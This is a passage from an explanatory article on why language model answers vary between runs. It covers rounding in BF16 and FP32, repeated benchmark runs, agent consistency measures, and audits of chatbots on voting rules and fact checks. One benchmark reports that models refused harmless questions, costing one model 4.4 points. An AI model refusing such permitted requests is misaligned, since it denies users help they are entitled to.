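Much of the 9.15-point standard deviation on AIME'24 comes from the test's small size. One problem is worth 3.33 points on AIME'24 and 0.2 points on MATH500. If answers were equally unstable on both tests and changed independently of one another, the standard deviation would be √(500/30), or about 4.1, times as large on AIME'24. For the first model, the 1.04 points on MATH500 would become 4.2 on AIME'24, a little under half of what Yuan and colleagues measured. For the second, 1.59 points would become 6.5, more than they measured.

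The first model's 9-point standard deviation also overstates the typical effect of rounding. If the model had a 50% chance of answering each of the 30 problems correctly, the expected standard deviation would be 9.1 points, but it is unlikely that every answer was that uncertain. Several answers may have changed together in some configurations, and chance probably played a part, since a standard deviation based on 12 results is itself uncertain by about a fifth. The result still shows that a score on a 30-question test can be very unstable.

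Longer answers are also more likely to change between runs, because each token is another chance of a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 2,048. If each token choice had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, the rate in the batching experiment, a 100-token answer would have a 17% chance of containing at least one change, and a 1,000-token answer an 85% chance. Near-ties also seem to be more frequent in reasoning. Du and colleagues found them 1.7 times as often in reasoning models as in ordinary models of the same size.

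On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same problem typically varied by more than 9,000 tokens between configurations, compared with about 210 tokens or less for the other two models. The accuracy of those two models also varied less, though a model that can solve only a few of the problems has little room to vary.

FP32 greatly reduced the differences but did not always remove them. On MATH500, the first model's text differed between configurations for over 90% of problems in BF16 and fewer than 6% in FP32. On the hardest set of programming problems, 24% of its texts still differed in FP32. Yuan and colleagues also developed LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32, to get most of the benefit with less memory.

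They advise anyone with the resources to sample many answers and report the average. At a temperature of 0.7, the first model's average accuracy on AIME'24 in BF16 had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. These figures include variation from random sampling as well as rounding, which may be why the standard deviation with 64 answers was slightly higher in FP32, at 0.7 points.

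### Which probabilities move

A token changes only when the probabilities shift enough to alter the choice, and most shifts are too small to do that. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves. They ran four models on four types of chip, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, and placed each test question in a batch with other exam questions. They repeated each run 50 times and compared the probabilities up to the first point where any of the texts diverged.

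Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied the most, by similar amounts across that range, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly varied. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The results were similar for all four models and all four chips.

The softmax function explains the pattern. With only two possible tokens, the probability of the first is

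p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

and a small change in the gap between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.991. Fu and colleagues checked the scores before the softmax and found that they varied by similar amounts whether the token was probable or not.

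Rounding therefore matters mainly where the training data has left two answers with nearly equal scores. In the earlier example of two years with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the gap in scores is about 0.41. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching in BF16 changed the gap by more than 0.375 only about once in a thousand steps, so on a model like theirs, rounding would almost never change the greedy answer in that example. Rounding is more likely to change the answer when the training text supports two facts almost equally, as with the invented people who had two conflicting biographies in the experiments by Pham and colleagues.

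Researchers disagree about whether larger batches make answers vary more. Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs on one chip and found that variation increased with batch size. Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware and found that it decreased. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a text processed alone and found almost no effect between batches of 2 and 64. These studies measured different things, and their results don't support a simple rule that a server handling fewer requests gives more consistent answers.

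Fu and colleagues tested only BF16, English prompts and models small enough for a single GPU. They expect rounding to affect sampled text as well, and it can, because a shifted probability may change which token is selected even with the same random seed. But a shift of a few percentage points in either direction would make little difference to how often each answer appears over many samples.

### Different wording and different answers

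Counting texts that differ overstates the problem for someone who only needs the right answer. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs while running in BF16 and again in FP16. Only 26% of the texts were identical, but on 98% of the problems the two programs had the same outcome when tested. Two programs can have different variable names or comments and still do the same thing.

The final answer sometimes changes too. Of 100 maths problems, the same model solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. Its accuracy was almost identical, at 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, even though 19 individual results had changed. Llama-3.2-3B got 66% of such problems right with its usual prompt format, and only 2% of its results changed.

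In *Same Request, Different Answer*, caching changed the text of 45% of 500 maths answers from a model whose weights were compressed to about four bits each. Only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine became right and three became wrong, a difference within the range of chance. With 16-bit weights, caching changed the text of 7 of 200 answers, and none changed between right and wrong.

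Zhu and colleagues found more frequent changes on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions. Across five models, 8% to 17% of final answers in BF16 and 4% to 6% in FP16 differed from the same model's answers in FP32. When they ran FP32 on other types of GPU, about 0.01% of answers differed. These percentages do not measure how often two BF16 runs would disagree with each other, since both could differ from FP32 in the same way. A changed answer is also not necessarily a new mistake, because the FP32 answer may have been wrong.

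How often the answer itself changes probably depends on how strongly the model favours one answer. The maths model in the caching experiment solved about nine in ten problems, and few of its results changed. Qwen2.5-3B solved about a quarter of the problems, and nearly a fifth of its results changed. Du and colleagues caution that two models are too few to establish a relationship between accuracy and how often results change, but such a relationship would make sense. A model that strongly favours one result can reach it through many different wordings, while a model that gives two results similar probabilities may reach either.

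## How often answers change when a test is repeated

Most published scores for language models come from a single run of a test. Sampling and rounding can both change the answers, so a second run may produce a different score, or the same score with different questions answered correctly. Researchers can measure how often each happens by repeating the test.

### Ten runs of eight tests

In 2024, Atil and colleagues gave five models the same eight multiple-choice tests ten times, with the temperature set to zero and a fixed seed. The tests had 100 to 282 questions each, on subjects such as European history, accounting and college mathematics. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3, all now far behind the best models. On some tests, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

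Agreement rates for the whole text and for the extracted answer can be very different, even for the same ten runs. In one test, GPT-4o had to pick a funny alteration of a band's or film's name, with a few solved examples in the prompt. It never produced identical text in all ten runs for any question, but it picked the same option every time on 95% of them. In college mathematics, the text also never matched across all ten runs, and the chosen option matched on only 50% of the questions.

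Atil and colleagues also calculated a best and a worst possible accuracy for each set of ten runs. The best possible accuracy counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the worst possible accuracy counts it only if every run did. The largest gap was about 70 points, for Mixtral in college mathematics, where the two figures were 75% and 3%. Both figures combine the runs question by question, and no single run scored close to either. The median run scored 31.5%. If Mixtral had had an independent 31.5% chance of getting each question right in each run, it would have got about 98% of the questions right at least once. It got a quarter of them wrong in all ten runs, so even this very unstable model had persistent weaknesses.

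These figures make it possible to separate repeatable errors from varying ones. The share of questions with the same answer on all ten runs, minus the share that were right on all ten, is the share with the same wrong answer every time. The results for two models in college mathematics were very different:

| Share of questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all ten runs | 34% | 44% |
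| Right on some runs only | 5% | 44% |
| Same wrong answer on all ten runs | 55% | 6% |
| Wrong on all ten runs, with different answers | 6% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 had an agreement rate of 89% and GPT-4o only 50%, but GPT-3.5 was consistent mainly because it kept making the same mistakes. GPT-4o's median accuracy was 69%, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5.

The table also helps explain why scores on actual runs differ much less than the best and worst possible scores. The test had 100 questions, and GPT-4o got 44 of them right on some runs but not others. If it had an independent 50% chance of getting each of those 44 right, its score would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The best and worst of ten runs would then typically be about 10 points apart, while the best and worst possible scores are 44 points apart.

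Some of the changes may come from the program that extracted the answers, which used many hand-written rules. The exact rates are also weak evidence about current models. The tendency for longer answers to agree less often is a more lasting result.

### Steady scores and changing answers

A model's score can stay almost constant while many of its answers change. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it picked the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B scored 59.0% on a general knowledge test, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the ten runs, but it was consistent on only 53% of the questions. Most of the small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) were consistent on between 50% and 80% of questions.

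Scores stay steady mostly because independent changes in answers largely cancel out on a long test. The second test that Pinhanez and colleagues used had 1,273 medical exam questions. If a model had an even chance of answering each one correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points, even though none of its answers would be dependable. A steady score on a large test is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are consistent.

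Models with similar scores can also differ widely in consistency. At a temperature of 0.7, two models fine-tuned on medical text scored 73% and 70% on the medical questions. The first was consistent on 89% of them and the second on 60%.

Three larger models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, did much better and were consistent on 96% to 99% of the general-knowledge questions at their best temperatures. Most of their errors were repeatable. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions and inconsistent on only 2%. However, the consistency test was easy to pass. Most experiments stopped the models after three tokens, which left little room for runs to diverge. Also, a model with a 90% chance of choosing an option on each run would choose it in at least nine of ten runs 74% of the time.

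Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, repeated a task with longer answers, asking GPT-5 to write test cases in Alloy, a language for describing the structure of software precisely. Each test case was a small example that should satisfy or break a requirement, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses". In three runs with the same instructions, GPT-5 produced 247, 251 and 246 valid cases out of 258, near 96% each time. Cunha and Macedo conclude that randomness did not significantly affect GPT-5's overall effectiveness. The totals are consistent with this, but the number of valid cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

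The 30 invalid cases included both kinds of error. One requirement was that "A professor cannot teach colleagues", where colleagues meant professors who teach a course together. In all three runs, GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professors, and all nine of its examples of breaking the rule were wrong. Many students had made the same mistake. The 11 syntax errors all came from one mistake in writing an empty relation, but it occurred three times in the first run, twice in the second and six times in the third.

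The clearest comparison of scores and answers comes from LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion language model. Instead of writing from left to right, this type of model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, many at a time. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA-1.5 ten times on two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, changing only the random seed. The score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but pairs of runs gave different answers to an average of 12% of the questions.

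With only two options, one run was right and the other wrong each time their answers differed. Nearly all of these differences cancelled out in the scores, since two scores with that standard deviation typically differ by only about 1 point. The size of the effect depended on the task, and changing the seed made no difference on a set of programming problems. On both tests, runs with identical seeds matched exactly.

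Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another. Fang and colleagues gave the original LLaDA science questions with three to five options and varied how many random samples it processed at once. On average, 13% of the answers changed between any two settings, but only 8% changed between right and wrong.

### Sixteen tries at easy questions

In November 2026, a Google team tested much stronger models on questions that most people find easy, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The team asked 18 models each of 544 questions six times, at the companies' default sampling settings and without tools. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The questions in 79 of the families include images. One shows a picture of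 coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

If a model answers a question correctly c times in six runs, the estimated chance that four tries are all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the formula from Yao and colleagues, with four tries picked from six. It gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. The score for a family multiplies the results for its four questions:

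family pass^4 = ∏ⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where cⱼ is the number of correct answers to question j. This estimates the chance that all 16 tries, four at each question, are right. It is a strict measure, because a single wrong answer among the family's 24 runs reduces the score from 1 to 1/3.

The opposite measure is the chance that at least one of the 16 tries is right:

family pass@4 = 1 − ∏ⱼ C(6 − cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

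Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for every model, and the researchers infer that the best models rarely fail for lack of ability.

The inference is too strong because a family gets 100% if the model answers any one of its four questions correctly in at least three of the six runs, even if it gets the other three questions wrong every time. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest came from questions it got wrong on only some runs.

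Small differences between models on one try become large when every try must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to succeed. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 of those points, since the exam counts a refusal as a failure. Across all 18 models, 95% of the failures were wrong answers.

### Errors that cluster on particular questions

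The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try and averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to be right. The drop would have been much larger if failures were spread evenly. With the same independent chance of success on every try, the score for all 16 tries would be between 52% (0.96^16) and 72% (0.98^16).

The third column of this table applies the same calculation to each model's accuracy on one try, shown in the second column. The fourth column instead raises the model's average pass^4 on single questions to the fourth power. This estimate allows for failures to cluster on particular questions but assumes that failing one question in a family does not make the model more likely to fail the others.

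| Model | One try | All 16, failures spread evenly | All 16, failures clustered by question | All 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

The measured scores are 22 to 32 points above the values in the third column but only 2 to 3 points above those in the fourth. Errors therefore cluster strongly on particular questions and only weakly on whole families. A model that fails one question usually answers the closely related questions in its family correctly. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions.

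Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which received 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three received 11 wrong answers in total. Something about that question's picture or wording probably misleads many models. A faulty question could produce the same pattern, but the team had checked this family by hand. In a separate audit of the whole exam, an AI judge found that only about 3% of the wrong answers might be defensible.

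Nearly all the errors of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were repeatable. It had a 2.2% chance of failing a question on one try and a 2.1% chance of failing the same question four times in a row. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 31.3% and 16.4%, so many more of its errors varied from run to run.

More reasoning especially reduced errors that varied between tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 rose from 74.3% at a low reasoning setting to 92.4% at the highest, while its chance of solving a question at least once in four tries was 97.9% at both. The extra reasoning made it more consistent on questions it could already answer but helped it solve almost no new ones. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did about equally well at both settings.

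Reasoning helped less with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased the family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, and the most common were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI judge classified the causes, and a second judge from another company found almost the same share of perception errors.

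The top nine models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text-only questions and 64% to 89% on questions with images, so the overall scores understate how reliable the models are with text. In 40% of failed answers, the model was off by one or had a single wrong element.

A smaller group of errors resembles the shortcuts that Hu and colleagues describe. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. Repeating such a question may well produce the same wrong answer.

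The scores also do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because the team selected questions that models had already failed. It accepted an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a variant only if it caused at least one failure among seven models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the team had finished writing the questions, so their failures did not affect this initial selection. However, the team later used answers from some of the tested models to check the questions and decide which variants to drop.

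People also make mistakes on these questions. The team kept a family only if at least three of four people solved the original question, and people still got 9% of the retained originals wrong, working without calculators or other tools. The team didn't ask them the same question repeatedly or give them the variants, so there is no human score for 16 tries.

### Agents that repeat a task

An agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes a task, so two runs can differ in result, path and cost. Rabanser and colleagues measured each of these differences separately by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. The tasks were 165 general assignments from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it.

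Their measure of outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that failed every task every time would therefore have perfect outcome consistency.

Five runs is a small sample, so chance agreement between runs can raise the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average over five runs, but 0 over an unlimited number. The measure also depends partly on accuracy. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on every task would score at least 0.81 simply because it seldom failed.

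Two measures show how similar the paths are. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. The second compares the order of the actions, by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose one run looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund, while another checks the policy before looking up the booking. Both contain the same actions, so they score 1 on the first measure. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, so they score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, on the second.

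For cost, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as money, time or calls to outside software, by its average. They average these ratios and apply

C_res = exp(−average ratio)

so that identical costs score 1, and a standard deviation of half the average scores 0.61. Low scores make budgeting difficult even if the agent always finishes its task. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next for an identical request.

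Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but in different orders. Their token and compute use also varied widely, especially on GAIA. A broader score that combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of new models, but hardly at all on GAIA.

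The version of the paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects a mistake in the preprint's calculation of outcome consistency, so figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong. The newest models it tests include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than the leading models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Agents built on those newer models may be more consistent.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail more tasks on every run, which the researchers' formula counts as consistency. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

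Faulty answer keys do not seem to explain the inconsistency. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the main analysis used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably but did not reliably raise consistency. This makes sense because an agent that always gives the same correct answer will always fail against a wrong key, which lowers its accuracy but not its consistency.

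The experiment does not isolate a single cause of the variation. Rounding differences affect all the models, and the reasoning models also ran at their companies' default sampling settings. An agent that browses the web may also find different pages on different runs. Small changes in the instructions could also affect the results. Many of the agents did worse when the researchers reworded the same request, although most still performed well when a fifth of their software calls were made to fail.

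## What fact-checkers and researchers see in public chatbots

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the model version and often the temperature. Someone who opens ChatGPT or Gemini usually has much less control. The company chooses the sampling settings, adds hidden instructions, decides how the model can search the web, and may change any of this without notice. Audits of public chatbots show which errors people may encounter, but they are weaker evidence than laboratory tests about what causes those errors.

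### Ten weeks of daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers several chatbots and 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers wrote a benchmark answer to each question and marked the chatbots' repeated answers by hand.

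They used five criteria. Factuality means that the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly. Transparency covers sources and admissions of uncertainty, and timeliness means that the information is current. Civic responsibility means being balanced on democratic questions and not amplifying misinformation. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of a question. This last criterion combines two problems with different causes, because chance alone can change the answer to an identical question, and rewording the question can change the answer even with greedy decoding.

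The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the misinformation central to the more sensitive civic topics. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. For example, England charges many adults for prescriptions and the other three nations don't. England has about 84% of the UK's population, so its rules probably dominate British writing about public services, and a model trained on that writing would tend to repeat them. But a chatbot could also make this mistake by using a web page written for England, or by leaving out the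 exception when it shortens a correct answer. The daily answers alone aren't enough to tell which of these caused the mistakes.

Repeated tests of public chatbots are more useful for studying changes. If a chatbot had an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly each day, over 70 days it would give about 14 wrong answers and switch between right and wrong about 22 times. If it was instead right for the first 40 days and wrong for the last 30, sampling could not plausibly explain this, and something in the product or on the web must have changed. Frequent switching is harder to interpret, because search results can also differ from day to day.

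### Asking again after a fact check

In an earlier trial, Full Fact used its own articles to test whether new information on the web would change chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about a circulating claim just before publishing a fact check, and asked again afterwards. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, with some entries covering several models. Full Fact did not give the total number of answers, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate.

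Many of the errors concerned fake or mislabelled images. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, and all three corrected their answers once the fact check was online. Grok also corrected its answer about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro did not.

Some corrected answers drew on Full Fact's new articles, and web search explains those corrections much better than sampling does. The trial has no comparison group for the other corrections, because it did not include a second round of questions before publication to show how many answers would have changed anyway.

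Grok first attributed an invented remark about the UK to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check, it no longer attributed the remark to him but wrongly answered that he was not the mayor. The second error could have come from training text written before he took office in January 2026, or from random sampling when Grok generated the answer.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, the interface software developers use to reach a model, rather than ordinary ChatGPT. It also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection matters because many of the errors were about pictures, and a model that cannot open a link may have to guess what the picture shows.

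Google responded that the Gemini models were out of date and that the developer channel did not represent how most people use AI. It reported that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. However, the retest used a different interface and probably a different model, and it took place later, when Full Fact's articles were available to search. The result is good news for anyone who asks now, but it does not show that the website would have answered correctly when the claims were new.

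Chatbots have done better in some other tests of false claims. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they outperformed ordinary search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines but still contradicted the falsehoods most of the time.

### Voting rules that had changed

US election rules differ between states and change often, so a chatbot that learned last year's rule can mislead a voter. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation. In mid-June 2026 they asked six models 15 practical questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. The models were the companies' free defaults, with web search available.

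Of the 900 English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best in English, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%.

Some of the outdated answers could cause people to lose their vote. If the signature on an Arizona mail ballot does not match the one on file, the voter has five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. With the election on Tuesday 3 November, the deadline is that Sunday, but the old rule would put it on the following Tuesday, so a voter who relied on it could be two days late. All six models also missed a 2025 court ruling at least once when answering a question about Pennsylvania, and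 wrongly warned that a missing date on the outer envelope could by itself invalidate a ballot.

de la Fuente and colleagues compare the states to work out why the models failed. In Arizona, the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart, which suggests to them that current information was hard for any model to find. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, so they suspect differences between the models themselves. This is a sensible use of the data, but it doesn't settle where the Arizona error came from. Old training text that all the models share would produce the same pattern as old web pages that they all find.

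Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. The researchers think the models probably hadn't searched the web for these answers and so relied on what they had learned in training. But the models may have skipped the search on particular kinds of question, so the lack of a search may not be why the answers were incomplete.

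A model's reliability can depend on whether it searches the web. Anthropic says Claude has a fixed training dataset and does not automatically know about later events, but can find them when web search is on. For the US midterms, the company used more than 600 prompts to check whether election questions triggered a search. If a chatbot searches the first time it is asked a question but relies on its training the next time, it can give a current answer and then an outdated one.

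The Institute's test could not measure this, because it asked each model each question only once per language. The researchers did find that a model could be right about a rule in one answer and wrong in another. Utah asks mail voters for four identifying digits, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, nine of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, but with so few answers it could also be chance.

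de la Fuente and colleagues warn that a single run is a snapshot rather than a stable measure of how the models differ. That is right for individual answers but too cautious for the larger gaps. Each model gave 150 English answers. If sampling affected each one independently, a model's score would have a standard deviation of about 4 points at most between runs. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, so random draws cannot account for the difference. A later update to either model could still remove it.

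The models were much better at rejecting false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions about past controversies, the models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in four of 300. They did worse on vaguer concerns, and five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The researchers attribute the good results to the many news reports and fact checks about well-known claims. A new or local rumour would not have that coverage.

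### Seven products before the midterms

A larger test followed in the autumn. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports results for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The consultancy Dewey Digital ran the test for Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, using Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as questions. By late October, it had collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

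In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. About a third of Claude's answers contained such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample had the same number of answers from each product, the other four would average about 7%. Across all seven products, 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Gardner concludes that the choice of platform matters more than the choice of question.

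In early November, McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic pointed out that part of the research had used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

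Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an API request may lack the consumer product's instructions and filters. de la Fuente and colleagues give the same warning about five of their six models. Researchers could easily resolve the objection by sending the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both sets of answers. The comparison would also show how much the instructions and filters help.

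In a separate experiment, NPR reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates to consider after two or three prompts, some of which mentioned that the user was in a hurry. The answers changed after new messages in the conversation, so the changes are not evidence of non-determinism. OpenAI's reply concerned this experiment, which it called unrepresentative of how most voters use ChatGPT.

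The products also changed during the campaign. Gardner reports that the platforms cited social media much less in October than before. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, from the autumn. ChatGPT's results from June and October therefore come from different products, even if the questions are the same.

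### A format change in the middle of a study

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, shows how much a product change can disturb a comparison. States United collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in September and October 2025, and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. It found none in another 402 answers collected in January and February 2026.

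Better models may explain some of this improvement, but the test also changed between rounds. The second round covered three states instead of six and asked a wider range of questions. Around 2 February, Google also began replacing its written summaries of election topics, which had averaged 225 words, with a list of links under a fixed nine-word message. A list of links cannot give a wrong deadline, but ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its result is more impressive. It still left out declared candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor.

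The format change also interfered with a test of personalization. States United wanted to compare a private browser window with a Google account that had a history of visiting sites sceptical of US elections. All 79 answers from the account came after the switch and were lists of links, so comparing them with the earlier summaries would mix the effects of the account and the new format. When the private window also returned only links, the sources were similar, with an average of 1.6 links to state government sites compared with 1.9 for the account. The choice of sources therefore shows little sign of personalization, but the account might still have affected a written answer.

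The researchers asked Google AI why the format had changed, and its reply mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and revenue. The reply is weak evidence of Google's reasons, because a chatbot generates an explanation of its maker's decisions the same way it generates any other answer.

Events outside the product can cause the same confusion. Sarah Cen led a study of the 2024 US election campaign in which researchers questioned 12 models almost daily for about four months (Fortune, 2025). After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate, the models associated Biden less strongly with nearly every adjective except "incompetent". The timing suggests that the news caused these changes, but the researchers caution that it may not have.

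### Separating the possible causes

None of these audits isolates a single cause, though some can exclude particular ones.

| Possible cause | A test that would isolate it | What these audits can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Ask many times within a few minutes | The largest gaps between models in the Institute's test are too big for sampling alone |
| Model or product update | Ask a fixed model version alongside the public product | The Institute collected its answers in mid-June, which makes updates an unlikely explanation for differences within its data |
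| Web search | Supply the same saved search results each time | Full Fact's before-and-after trial points to search where an answer drew on a new article |
| Personalization | Use a new account and an established one at the same moment | The Institute excluded it for five of six models by using no account or history |
| Old or skewed training text | Turn search off and ask about rules that changed at different dates | None of the audits separates old training text from old web pages |

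Researchers who test a chatbot through an API can often request a named model and start without any user history, but they may miss instructions and safeguards built into the public website. If they use the website, they see what the public sees but can't tell which version of the model produced it. Testing both would let them check whether an error occurs only in the public product or also in the underlying model.

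Asking the same question several times a day would also help researchers tell whether a chatbot has changed. A chatbot that is right half the time will be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday a quarter of the time, even if nothing about it has changed. Suppose researchers ask ten times each day and get two right answers on Sunday and nine on Monday. If the chance of a right answer had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The researchers could then look for an update or a change in the search results.

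Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. Daily records can show when an answer changed, and asking the same question several times each day would show whether the change was larger than the chatbot's ordinary variation.

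## Trials of lower temperature and exactly repeatable computation

People who run a model on their own computers can make its answers more consistent in two ways. They can lower the temperature, so that sampling picks the most probable tokens more often. They can also change how the server does its arithmetic, so that the same request always produces the same text. Neither method adds information about which answer is right.

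### What a lower temperature does to accuracy

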